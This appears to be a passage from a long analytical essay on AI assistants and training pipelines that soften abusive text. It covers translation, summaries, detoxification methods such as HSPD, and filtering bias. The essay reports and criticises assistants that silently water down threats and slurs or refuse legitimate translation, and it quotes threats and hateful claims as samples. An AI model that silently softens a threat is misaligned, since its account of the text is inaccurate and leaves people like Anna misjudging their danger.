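Some survivors prefer mild words. Coates and Wade (2007) point out that victims may misdescribe violence to keep themselves safe, stay in control of their situation or avoid condemnation. An employee may write "inappropriate comments" because the manager who decides next month's shifts will see the complaint. An assistant that insisted on the full quotation could put the employee in danger. Someone may also not want to write the slur down, or may consider "he hurt me" a sufficient answer to a friend. Respecting a survivor's wording also means not making it stronger. A clerk who changes "he kissed me" to "he forced his mouth on mine" has added a claim, even if that claim is likely to be true.

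Standard wording can spare people from telling their story repeatedly. *An AI-Based Approach to Early Reporting and Justice Initiation* (2026) describes a chatbot that questions survivors of image-based sexual abuse, in which someone makes or shares intimate images without consent. The chatbot then drafts a report, in a language the survivor chooses, that can be sent to platforms and the police at the same time. This could help people who find the process too difficult to start. But in *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury*, Qiwei, Kennon and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 survivors of the same kind of abuse and found that platforms' reporting systems often forced complex harms into narrow categories. A draft is safer if it has room for the survivor's own description next to the standard terms.

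Readers need protection too. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that reading about trauma was an emotional burden for the people who transcribed and analysed the interviews. Exposure may matter most to the people abuse usually targets. *Whose Judgments Count?* (2026) points out that the same content may be harmless or toxic depending on a person's social position and experience. Other Jewish staff, for example, may be the quickest to recognise the manager's remark as dangerous and the least willing to come across it unprepared.

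A published account may also have to leave out a name, a town or an unusual job to protect the employee's privacy, but it doesn't have to change what the manager said. The sentence "A worker at a small firm reported that a manager had used an antisemitic slur and said that Jews should be gassed" keeps the accusation without identifying the employee.

### Protecting readers without changing the record

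Several methods protect readers while keeping more of the complaint than a paraphrase does.

| Method | What the reader sees | What the reader can still find out | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | "This complaint quotes an antisemitic slur and a remark about killing", followed by the full text | Everything | Doesn't help people whose job is to read on |
| Marked omission | "My manager called me a [antisemitic slur omitted] and said people like me should be gassed" | Everything except the slur | Readers depend on whoever wrote the label |
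| Sealed original | A short summary, with a note saying where the full complaint is | Everything, if they have access | Busy readers may never open it |
| Unmarked paraphrase | "My manager made inappropriate comments about my background" | Almost nothing | Readers don't know that anything is missing |

A marked omission is usually the best choice for a document that many people will read. The label should give the type of word removed and the group it targets, because a tribunal would learn no more from "[offensive content removed]" than from "inappropriate comments". The document should also identify who made the omission. If the omitted words are in dispute, the tribunal needs the original.

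*Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025) describes a system that drafts police reports from recordings. Where the transcript lacks a necessary detail, the system leaves a marker labelled "INSERT", and officers must edit every marker before they can go on to the next step. A tired officer could still fill a gap incorrectly, but the marker stops the model from writing a fluent sentence that hides the gap. A summarising tool could mark the words it has left out in the same way.

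Zhu and colleagues replaced the survivors' names with pseudonyms before the analysis, and the lead researcher kept the list matching them in a password-protected folder. A human resources department could treat the complaint similarly, by circulating a version with the slur marked as omitted and keeping the dated original for the investigator. The employee should approve any summary before it circulates and be able to put the gassing remark back in.

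## What happens when an AI assistant translates or summarises abusive text?

Suppose Anna, who can't read German, gets a message from a man she recently stopped dating: "Ich mach dich fertig, du Schlampe. Ich weiß, wo du wohnst." She asks an AI assistant what it says. A close translation is "I'll finish you, you slut. I know where you live." But the assistant might answer "I'm very upset with you. I know your address", which gives her little reason to call the police.

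People who ask an assistant to make their own draft polite can compare the two versions and reject the new one. Anna can't check the translation because she doesn't understand the original. She asked what the man had written, not for a polite version of it, so a softened translation gives her false information about him.

A faithful translation needn't be word for word. The Quebec French swear word "tabarnak" comes from "tabernacle", but translating it as "tabernacle" would lose the swearing. "Ich mach dich fertig" can threaten violence, but people also say it before a football match. The insult and the remark about Anna's home make a threat much more likely here.

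A summary has to leave things out, but it can be polite and still accurate. "He insults you, seems to threaten you and says he knows where you live" contains no rude words but gives Anna most of the information she needs. "He is upset and mentions your address" is no more polite, and it omits the threat.

### Refusal and softening

An assistant that won't translate the message in full can refuse, soften it silently, or soften it and say so. If it refuses, Anna knows she hasn't read the message. If it tells her it has used milder words, she can ask for the exact ones. Silent softening is the most misleading, because she thinks she knows what the man wrote.

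*What's Taboo for You?* (2025) is the most direct test of whether an AI model softens abusive text without saying so, though it used paraphrase rather than translation. Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues collected 599 expressions, including racist, homophobic and misogynistic slurs, and found 23,347 English sentences on the web that contained them. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each sentence three times, without asking it to be polite. It refused 232 of the 70,041 requests (0.3 per cent).

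Ten native English speakers with a background in linguistics then judged a sample of the originals and paraphrases, without knowing which were which. They put each sentence in one of four categories, from formal or polite (1) to taboo (4).

| Category of the original | Paraphrases in the same category | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| Formal or polite | 87.1% | +0.16 |
| Informal | 51.8% | −0.38 |
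| Derogatory | 37.9% | −0.87 |
| Taboo | 15.6% | −1.70 |

More than half of the taboo sentences (51.6 per cent) became informal. The average shift implies that roughly another sixth became formal or polite, so about two-thirds were no longer offensive. Inconsistent labelling might explain some of this, since a taboo sentence can only move down the scale. But overall, inconsistent labelling should move about as many sentences up as down, and a statistical test strongly rejected an even split.

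One of the originals addressed someone by a slur for gay men and then asked about HIV risk. The three paraphrases began "Hello, individual", "Hey, individual" and "Hey there". All three kept the question, and one kept the writer's vulgar description of oral sex, but none showed that the writer had used a slur.

The study measured how offensive the sentences were, not whether their claims had changed. It tested only one model, from 2024, and only in English. Someone who asks for a paraphrase expects different words and may not mind milder ones, but Anna has good reason to expect a threat to remain a threat.

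### What translation studies measure

AI models sometimes refuse to translate text. *MultiSlav* (2025) found that GPT-3.5 returned nothing for 0.55 per cent of its translations of a standard test set, and Google's PaLM-2 for 0.12 per cent. Few sentences in that set touch on sensitive subjects, so the rates for abusive messages could be much higher. The filters were also inconsistent, allowing "When the official arrived, the apartment exploded" to be translated into Polish but not into Czech.

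In *Translate, then Detect* (2025), which used toxic and inoffensive posts in 17 languages, Llama 3.1 8B sometimes refused to translate posts into English. After further training on translation examples, it refused less often in every language. Annotators checked samples of the apparent refusals in five languages and found that the retrained model had translated all of them. However, only 40 per cent of the sampled Arabic cases were real refusals, so the automatic counts for Arabic are probably too high.

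The same study gives indirect evidence that translation doesn't remove all abuse. When no classifier trained on similar data was available, translating posts and running an English toxicity classifier on them worked better in 13 of 16 languages than running a classifier on the original text. The English classifier couldn't have done this if translation had made the posts harmless. But it might still flag a softened threat such as "I'll make you regret this", so the result doesn't show that the translations were as threatening as the originals.

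Translation researchers have paid more attention to systems that add abuse than to systems that remove it. Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale*, found added toxicity in up to 5 per cent of translations, depending on the language. *Seamless* (2023), which describes a speech translation system, also concentrates on added toxicity. Adding abuse is a serious error, since it could make a friendly message frightening. But a system that made every threat polite would get a perfect score on a test that measured only added toxicity. *No Language Left Behind* (2022) sets a better standard for general-purpose translation, which is to translate toxic language faithfully without adding any.

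There is even less evidence about summaries. Zhu and colleagues measured how often models refused to process interviews with survivors of gun violence, but not whether the models softened what they did report. Some evaluations treat softening as an improvement. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (2025), a study of ways to steer summaries, states that a summary "must not reproduce hateful, harassing, or threatening language". A summary that quoted the threat to Anna would break this rule, even if the threat was the only important thing in the message.

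Assistants may also work from one another's output. For example, one model could translate a message for a case file that another model later summarises. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) points out that developers usually train models to avoid toxic content in single replies, but that few researchers have studied how toxicity changes as a text passes from one model to another.

None of these studies measures how often a current assistant weakens a threat when translating it, or how often it tells the user that it has done so. DetoxLLM's warning shows that software can flag a change of meaning, but DetoxLLM is designed to soften text. A direct test would have assistants translate threats, insults and hateful claims from several languages. One group of readers would then see the originals and another the translations, and both would report what the sender threatens to do and how seriously.

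### How training could cause softening

Developers can train a model by rewarding good answers and penalising toxic ones. Suppose the reward is

R = Q − λ × T,

where Q is the quality of the translation, T is its toxicity and λ is the weight of the penalty. A faithful translation of Anna's message might have Q = 0.95 and T = 0.9, and a softened one Q = 0.80 and T = 0.1. If λ is 0.3, the faithful version earns 0.68 and the softened one 0.77. The model therefore learns to soften, though the reward also counts quality. With these invented numbers, softening wins whenever λ is above about 0.19.

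The penalty does this because it depends only on the output. A better one would compare the output with the source and penalise only abuse that the model added.

A penalty can also discourage criticism that contains no abusive words. *Beyond Sparse Rewards* (2024) describes training in which a second language model marks the toxic parts of a text. The instructions to that model define toxic language to include aggressive swearing, but their examples also mark the phrase "just not cut out for it" as toxic. A model trained this way might weaken a harsh but polite job reference as well as an insult.

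Training on human preferences could have a similar effect. Developers often ask people to choose between two answers, then train the model to produce more like the one they chose. Someone who doesn't know German might prefer the translation "I'm very upset with you" because it is more pleasant to read and seems just as fluent. Park's annotators often preferred the gentler rewrite of an insult, although they were judging detoxification rather than translation.

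Ferrara and colleagues attribute the softening they found to this kind of safety training. That is plausible, but they didn't test a version of the model without it. The informal sentences in their study also became more formal on average, though they contained nothing offensive, so part of the shift may come from the model's general tendency to write formally. Comparing the same model before and after safety training would help separate the two explanations. *Translate, then Detect* shows that training can change how often a model refuses, but it doesn't show why the model refused in the first place, and it didn't measure softening.

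### What developers ask for

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) told models to comply with limited requests to translate, paraphrase or summarise text that the user supplies, even if they would normally avoid producing such content. The company argued that this adds little risk because the user already has the text. In one example, the assistant translates a question about where to buy cannabis into German.

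This exception covers only "restricted or sensitive" content. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, in which Mowshowitz summarises an earlier version, lists dangerous information and personal data as restricted, and erotica and gore as sensitive. A separate rule on hateful content forbids slurs and insults aimed at protected groups but allows references to such language in critical, analytical or educational contexts. An assistant could reasonably quote the insult to Anna and attribute it to the man who sent it, but a cautious one might decide that her request doesn't fit any of those contexts.

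The rule about supplied text warns models against adding harmful material, but not against removing it. Another part of the Spec partly fills this gap by requiring the assistant to be explicit when it can't fulfil an instruction. An assistant that won't print "slut" should therefore say that it has left out an insult.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version of the Model Spec on 29 October 2026, organised around five values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about what the model does, and supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand and choose for themselves. Both values count against softening abusive text without saying so, since Anna can't decide how to respond to a threat she doesn't know about. Mowshowitz (2026), in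 *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in practice, so a large change to the rule on supplied text is unlikely but possible.

Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, as published in January 2026, Claude should not create false impressions through technically true statements or selective framing. It is also dishonest under the constitution to give someone a watered-down result while pretending otherwise. "He is upset and mentions your address" would clearly be selective framing if the assistant had noticed the threat and left it out.

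Such rules may not prevent softening that a model has learned as a habit of style. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* that OpenAI says its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Developers would have to test translations for lost threats as well as added insults.

The case is different if the man asks the assistant to translate his threat into English to send to Anna. The 2025 Spec forbids helping with illicit behaviour, and adds that calling something a translation doesn't excuse a prohibited action. The assistant should therefore refuse. Quietly softening the threat would spare Anna the insult but also hide the danger from her.

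### Four ways to answer

| Response | What Anna might read |
|---|---|
| Faithful translation | "I'll finish you, you slut. I know where you live." |
| Translation with a note on force | The same words, then "The first phrase can be a threat of violence, and the rest of the message suggests that it is one here." |
| Description with an offer | "He insults you, seems to threaten you and says he knows where you live. I can give you the exact words." |
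| Refusal | "I can't translate this message." |

For a victim like Anna, the translation with a note is usually best. "I'll finish you" sounds odd in English, and without the note she might take it for clumsy German humour. The note should explain the phrase without claiming to know what the man will do. A description may suit someone who has received dozens of these messages and only wants to know whether the latest contains a new threat. If the assistant refuses, Anna has to find another translator while she may be in danger, although the refusal at least suggests that something is wrong. Whichever answer she gets, she should keep the German message, because the police may want their own translation.

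An assistant can also tell her how to get help. One example in OpenAI's 2025 Spec involves a stranger outside a user's home. OpenAI approves of the assistant suggesting that the user call the emergency services, but considers it overstepping for the assistant to contact the police itself.

A content moderator who reviews posts in many languages normally needs a faithful translation. Platforms often treat threats and insults differently, and a softened translation could lead the moderator to leave a threat online. A note helps when a slur has no close English equivalent, but it should be separate from the translation so that the moderator can disagree with it. Describing a post instead of translating it reduces the moderator's exposure to abuse and may be enough for sorting a queue, but a description such as "he insults her" is too vague for the final decision. The assistant can replace a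 slur with a marked omission, but it can't leave out the words of a threat, because the moderator has to assess them. If the assistant refuses to translate, the most abusive posts may go unreviewed.

A child who receives the same message may be frightened by the exact words or not realise how serious they are. A description is usually better: "This person is being cruel to you and may be threatening to hurt you. Keep the message and show it to an adult you trust." If the sender is a parent, the assistant should suggest a teacher or a helpline instead. A faithful translation may suit an older teenager, especially with a note. Refusing could leave a child to deal with the message alone, and many would paste it into another app.

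The assistant often won't know the user's age. Children in immigrant families often translate for their parents, so a child who asks for a translation may not be the person who needs it. If a ten-year-old asks the assistant to translate a threatening letter to their mother, a gentle description might protect the child but leave the mother uninformed. The assistant could say that the letter contains a threat, ask the child to fetch their mother, and offer the full translation for her to read.

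## What does a model trained on softened text get wrong about the world?

Anna can ask for the exact words of a softened translation, but a language model in training learns only from the text its developers collect. Some of that text is soft because developers rewrote harmful passages, and some because people published messages that a writing assistant had toned down.

### What rewriting can't put back

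Rewriting often turns many different sentences into the same one. "My manager called me a [slur]", "My manager screamed at me" and "My manager and I argued about the rota" can all become "My manager and I had a disagreement". Someone who reads only the rewritten sentence can't tell which of the three it replaced.

Information theory gives this limit an exact form. Let W be what happened, X the original report and Y the softened version. The mutual information between W and X is the amount, in bits, by which reading X reduces a reader's uncertainty about W:

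I(W; X) = H(W) − H(W | X),

where H(W) is the uncertainty before reading and H(W | X) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. If the rewriter knows nothing about the event except what X says, the data processing inequality holds:

I(W; Y) ≤ I(W; X).

However skilful the rewriter is, the softened version can't carry more information about the event than the original did.

No information about W is lost when I(W; X | Y) = 0, meaning that someone who has read the softened version Y would learn nothing more about W from the original X. Deleting "bloody" from "This bloody door is stuck" meets this condition if W is the state of the door, but not if W includes the speaker's mood. Replacing every slur for Germans with "[anti-German slur]" also meets it, unless W includes which slur the speaker chose.

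Suppose that of 1,000 workplace reports, 100 describe slurs and 900 describe ordinary disagreements. If a rewriter softens 80 of the 100 to "disagreement", the apparent rate of slurs falls from 10 per cent to 2 per cent. The average information each report gives about whether anyone used a slur falls from 0.47 bits to 0.07, a loss of about 85 per cent.

Someone who knew that the rewriter softened 80 per cent of the reports of slurs could work out the original total, since 20 / (1 − 0.8) = 100. They still couldn't tell which 80 of the 980 "disagreements" had involved a slur. Deleting those 80 reports would distort the rate almost as much as softening them, leaving 20 slurs in 920 reports (2.2 per cent), but it wouldn't add 80 false accounts of disagreements.

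The inequality no longer applies if the rewriter has knowledge of its own, because it can then add facts and errors that weren't in the original. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) includes an example in which a language model rewrote a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. In the new version, a parent tells a child that lynchings were often connected to racism, an explanation missing from the original page. But the printed opening leaves out the place, the year, the number of victims and the fact that they were Black. It also has the child describe people "hanging from trees", although the mob in Duluth used a lamp post.

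The inequality also concerns the information a text contains, which can differ from what a model learns from it. A small model might learn more from a clear explanation of a lynching than from a caption full of website clutter, even if the caption contains more facts. Finding out how softening affects a model therefore requires experiments.

### How HSPD softens a dataset

The rewriting method that Shao and colleagues published in April 2026 is called HSPD, short for Hierarchical Semantic-Preserving Detoxification. It works in three steps.

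The softening begins with a prompt that instructs a language model, Qwen2.5-3B, to turn harmful content into "legal and reasonable content that conforms to human values". The prompt gives one example, in which "this is a terrible fact" becomes "this is a bad fact", and includes no instruction to keep the meaning.

Next, the system suppresses words that a toxic model favours. Shao and colleagues made the toxic model by training a smaller one, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on the hate speech itself. Each time the larger model is about to choose a word, both models score every word in their vocabulary. The system measures the distance, δ, between their predictions and converts it into a number between 0 and 1:

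α = ln(1 + δ) / (1 + ln(1 + δ)).

It then finds the words that the toxic model prefers most strongly, compared with the larger model, and lowers their scores:

new score = old score − α × |toxic model's score|.

If δ is 1, α is about 0.41, so a word that scores 8 with the larger model and 10 with the toxic one drops to 3.9. When the models' predictions differ more, the system penalises more words, up to half the vocabulary. This step needs no list of slurs, but it doesn't distinguish words the toxic model favours because they are abusive from words it favours because hate speech often mentions them. A word like "Muslim" could lose points along with the insults around it.

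Finally, the system generates three rewrites at each of six levels of randomness and keeps the one with the best average score for low toxicity and embedding similarity to the original.

Shao and colleagues print five short examples of the results. Four of them change what a model could learn:

| Original | Rewrite | What a model could learn |
|---|---|---|
| An obscene complaint that foreigners infuriate the writer | "Foreigners just don't bother me, please move on." | The writer has no quarrel with foreigners |
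| A claim, using a slur, that Jews "are in charge" | "the Jews have taken control" | The same conspiracy theory, in cleaner words |
| A wish to stab the members of a Muslim family one by one | "I just want to intervene harshly" whenever I see your family | Somebody dislikes a family, for no stated reason |
| A complaint about "really noisy black chicks" | "quite noisy chicks" | The complaint has nothing to do with race |

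### What HSPD's tests measured

Shao and colleagues also trained five models other than GPT2-XL on the softened text. The table gives the probability of a toxic continuation in 25 tries and the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects where guessing earns about 25 per cent.

| Model | Toxicity before | Toxicity after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.54 | 0.18 | 31.8% | 30.8% |
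| LLaMA2-7B | 0.59 | 0.16 | 40.9% | 38.6% |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.79 | 0.16 | 34.1% | 32.8% |
| Falcon-7B | 0.59 | 0.13 | 39.3% | 35.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.39 | 0.20 | 49.4% | 46.4% |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 0.55 | 0.20 | 47.2% | 44.2% |

The 0.42 that the paper's abstract gives as the starting point for GPT2-XL is the score of the best earlier methods, so the improvement over the untreated model is larger than the abstract suggests. MMLU scores fell by 1 to 4 points for all six models. Shao and colleagues call the effect on downstream performance negligible, which is reasonable for GPT2-XL but understates the drop for Falcon.

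Neither measure tests a model's understanding of hate. MMLU covers school and professional subjects, and the toxicity score depends only on how the model writes. Shao and colleagues didn't test whether the models could recognise hate speech, name its targets or judge how serious it was. They also used only 640 softened texts, on models already trained on vast amounts of ordinary web text, so the added training probably changed how the models wrote more than it changed their knowledge.

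Some outputs suggest that models trained on softened text can express prejudice without abuse. One test prompt asserts that women who sleep with trans women are gay and should admit it. After this training, GPT2-XL continued it with "if necessary" and Falcon with "otherwise they are hypocritical", and both continuations accept the prompt's claim.

Shao and colleagues counted how often GPT2-XL used any of 50 word stems that were prominent in the original hate speech, and found a 40 per cent drop on the kinds of hatred covered in training. But the list includes "black", "gay", "jews", "kids" and "love" as well as slurs, so the drop could mean that the model had become less abusive, or that it mentioned Jewish and gay people less often.

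### When toxic text helps

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) did test recognition in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open language model, from scratch. Every training set contained the same amount of C4, a filtered collection of web pages, plus text from 4chan, a forum known for extreme abuse. The proportion of 4chan text ranged from 0 to 25 per cent.

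They expected the toxic text to help because of how models store concepts. A network represents a concept roughly as a direction in a space of numbers, and it has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions overlap. Li and colleagues measured the overlap, or entanglement, of concept i as

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, taken over every other concept j,

where each v is an arrow of length 1. In a toy model with only four dimensions for 12 patterns, a pattern that was rare in the training data overlapped heavily with others, and the overlap shrank as the pattern became more common. If toxicity behaves in the same way, a model that has rarely seen abuse will have a blurred concept of it.

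The results for Olmo-1B fit this idea. The more 4chan text a model was trained on, the better it answered yes-or-no questions about whether a statement was toxic. Simple classifiers using the model's internal activations also detected toxicity better, by about one percentage point on average. General ability barely changed. With the total amount of training text held constant, MMLU scores rose from 31.2 per cent without 4chan to 32.8 per cent with 20 per cent of it, then fell to 31.4 per cent with 25 per cent.

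The models trained on 4chan text produced more abuse without intervention, but they were easier to control afterwards. The table gives the toxicity of their output on prompts about demographic groups, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Later treatment | No 4chan | 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A prompt asking for respectful output | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on preferred answers (DPO) | 38.9 | 27.5 |
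| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering shifts the model's internal activations away from the toxic direction as it generates text, which works better if that direction is distinct. Strong steering made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, while weak steering did little damage. Steered models produced the least toxic output when 4chan made up 10 per cent of their training data, and larger shares made the output more toxic again.

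This experiment compared training with abusive text to training without it. It didn't test training on a polite rewrite of 4chan, so it doesn't directly show what softening does. The benefit might have come from 4chan's subjects or informal style instead of its abuse.

*Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (Wang, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) makes the second explanation less likely. The researchers took a nearly finished Olmo model and replaced about 5 per cent of its remaining training text with Reddit posts that had failed a toxicity filter. One version read only the harmless sentences from those posts, and it became no better at recognising toxic comments. Another read the full posts but was trained to predict only the harmless words. It recognised toxicity better than a model trained normally on the same posts, and produced much less toxic text. So a model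 can learn what abuse means without learning to write it, but it has to see the abuse in training.

*Cleansing the Artificial Mind* trained a small Llama model on pairs of toxic text and polite rewrites, rewarding it for preferring the polite version. The model's accuracy at recognising hate in 10,000 tweets rose from 76 to 84 per cent, perhaps because the contrast taught it what toxic text looks like. The result may therefore not apply to a model trained only on softened text. The model may also have improved less than the accuracy suggests, because a second measure, which doesn't depend on how readily the model labels tweets hateful, rose only from 0.69 to 0.71.

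A model trained to prefer the softened sentences in these pairs could still learn to call bad plans promising. The rewriting prompt calls for a focus on "growth and potential rather than criticism", and one of its examples replaces the claim that a dumb idea "won't work" with the claim that it "might need some refinement".

### Who disappears when developers filter

Most developers who worry about harmful training text delete it instead of rewriting it. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that recent ones include little detail about how the filters work. The paper cites an earlier experiment by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, in which filtering out toxic text made models worse at classifying toxicity. That agrees with the results from 4chan and Reddit.

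Stranisci and Hardmeier ran seven filters on web pages that mentioned real people. One, a list of sexual words that developers had used to clean C4, removed 4.2 per cent of the mentions of Western women and 2.3 per cent of those of Western men. For people from postcolonial countries or minorities, it removed 3.0 per cent of the mentions of women and 1.6 per cent of those of men. Filters for "quality" removed far more text, and more mentions of men than of women. Which group loses the most mentions therefore depends on the filter, and it isn't always the most vulnerable one.

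*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, a follow-up by Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), found a larger gap for transgender people. The same word list flagged 77 per cent of sentences with transgender terms and 49 per cent of those with cisgender terms. These rates are high partly because the comparison covered only sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged, so they can't be applied to all writing about trans people. One list of slurs flagged transgender terms slightly less often than cisgender ones, because it contained no slurs for trans people.

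Two students then judged 500 sentences from the study. They would have kept 88.5 per cent of what the filters flagged, including a remark that the public of the early 1970s was not ready for a Black woman who sang about sexual pleasure. Stranisci and colleagues deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so the figure probably overstates how often filters are wrong in general.

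Filters can also remove a group's own writing. *Data Caricatures* (2025) found that African American Language is often underrepresented and misrepresented in open training collections, and tested how 16 automatic filters treat it. This problem is related to the dialect bias of toxicity classifiers. A model trained on few texts by people targeted by slurs has fewer chances to learn what those slurs do to them. Softening could preserve more of this writing than deletion, but it would also standardise some of it.

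### Adding context or a label

Maini and colleagues tried to avoid both deleting harmful text and silently softening it. They scored web pages for safety from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe). A language model rewrote pages scored 1 to 3 as teaching material, such as textbook chapters, podcasts and conversations between parents and children, that explained why the subject was sensitive. The worst pages became dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, or moral lessons based on those dialogues. In some versions, the team also left unsafe text unchanged but inserted a warning marker throughout.

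The first prompt called for a summary that avoided explicit details, but the summaries often left out critical details, so the instructions changed. The final prompts required the model to keep all the ideas but make every sentence safe even out of context. Those requirements conflict, because a sentence that quotes a slur or states a racist's argument is rarely safe on its own.

Maini and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters and measured how often they complied with harmful requests after further training on mathematics. A model trained on raw web text complied 38.8 per cent of the time. Training only on the safest pages raised this to 43.8 per cent, which the team attributes to the model never having seen unsafe patterns. Adding the rewritten pages lowered the rate to 33.6 per cent, adding the refusals lowered it to 25.1, and adding the moral lessons lowered it to 20.0.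 With the warning markers, and a method of generating text that steers away from them, the rate was about 8 per cent. The models did about as well on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning as one trained on raw text.

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), Sam, Goyal and colleagues, from the same research group, varied when the rewritten and marked text entered training. A model trained on this text from the start scored 12.7 per cent on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, compared with 6.0 per cent for a model trained only on safe pages. Early exposure also made safe and harmful text easier to tell apart in the model's internal activations, especially with the markers. Sam and colleagues note that the models were trained on different amounts of artificial text, so timing may not explain the whole difference.

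These results favour rewriting with context over deletion. They provide less evidence about how rewriting compares with keeping the original, and they measure general knowledge and obedience to harmful requests, not understanding of hate. A model can learn from the Duluth conversation that lynching was wrong without learning whom the mob killed. Markers have an advantage here because they leave the original words in the text.

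### Shown and conjectured errors

There is fairly good experimental evidence for one kind of misunderstanding, though most of it concerns text that was missing from the training data rather than softened. The other kinds are plausible given what rewriters and filters remove.

| Possible error | What the evidence shows | What is still conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Failing to recognise hate | Small models that read little abuse recognised it less well | That reading softened abuse has the same effect |
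| Underrating how common it is | Softening lowers the rate recorded in the text | That a model believes the lower rate |
| Underrating how serious it is | Rewriters turn threats into vague hostility | That a model then takes real threats lightly |
| Not knowing who is targeted | Rewriters drop the names of groups, and filters remove text about some groups more often | That a model can't name the usual targets |
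| Misreading why victims react | Softened accounts leave out what the victim reacted to | That a model thinks victims oversensitive |

A model trained on softened text might underestimate how common slurs are because it learns from how often things appear in that text. But its training text also includes surveys, court judgments and news reports that state rates directly, and one good survey might outweigh thousands of softened anecdotes. The survey probably has more influence when the model is asked for a statistic. When asked to guess what happened in a particular office, the model may rely on the anecdotes instead.

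Developers usually train models further in how to respond to abuse, which could offset a tendency to take it too lightly. This training could even make a model treat a rude word as more serious than it is while missing a politely worded threat.

A model trained on softened text can misjudge how victims behave, because softening removes the cause of a reaction and often leaves the reaction in place. Suppose that, in the example of the 1,000 workplace reports, 60 of the 100 people who reported slurs resigned, compared with nine of the 900 who reported disagreements. If the rewriter softens 80 of the slur reports without regard to who resigned, 48 of those resignations now seem to follow a disagreement. The apparent share of people who resign after a disagreement rises from 1 per cent to 57 in 980, or 5.8 per cent. A model that learned this pattern would overestimate the likelihood of resigning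 after an ordinary disagreement by a factor of nearly six.

### An experiment that could separate them

A fair test needs facts that the model can't have learned elsewhere. Wang and colleagues used documents about fictitious entities in another part of their study, and that would work here too. Researchers could invent a town, several ethnic groups and a slur for each, then write thousands of workplace reports with known rates of slurs, threats and resignations. They would make five versions of the reports and add each version to the training text of a different, otherwise identical model.

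| Version | What the model reads | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The full reports | The standard for comparison |
| Faithful paraphrase | Machine rewrites that keep the slurs and threats | Shows the effect of machine-written text alone |
| Deletion | Harmful reports replaced by unrelated text of equal length | Shows the effect of missing facts |
| Silent softening | "Disagreement" in place of most slurs and threats | Shows the effect of misleading facts |
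| Labelled softening | The same, with a note giving the type of abuse and its target | Shows whether a label repairs the damage |

Each possible error needs its own questions. For recognition, the model would classify new reports that contain the invented slurs. For frequency, it would estimate how many of 100 reports from the town involve a slur. With the counts used above, a model that simply follows its text should answer ten after training on the originals, and two after silent softening or deletion. For targets, it would name the group that suffers the most abuse.

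It is harder to test whether a model misjudges how serious threats are, because a model that underestimates how common they are may also seem to underestimate their severity. The question should therefore state the facts ("A manager told an employee that people like him should be killed") and ask how urgently someone should act. A test of how the model judges victims should ask it to explain a resignation after reading a softened account, and again after reading the full one. If it blames the employee's sensitivity only the first time, it lacked facts about the case, but if it does so both times, it has learned a false generalization about people.

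The researchers would need to count refusals separately, since a model that refuses to discuss slurs may still understand them. They should also repeat each version several times and vary the share of harmful reports that they soften. If the model's estimate of slurs per 100 reports falls from ten with no softening to eight, five and two when 20, 50 and 80 per cent are softened, the rewriting is very likely the cause.

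The last step would be to tell each model the true rate, or show it a few hundred original reports, and then repeat the questions. Developers could easily fix any errors that disappeared, and could soften most of a collection as long as they kept a sample of originals. If some errors persisted, that would be a reason to label or keep the originals from the start. Most of the models in the experiments above had fewer than 10 billion parameters, so researchers should repeat the test on much larger ones, which may need far fewer unsoftened examples to infer what the polite versions left out.
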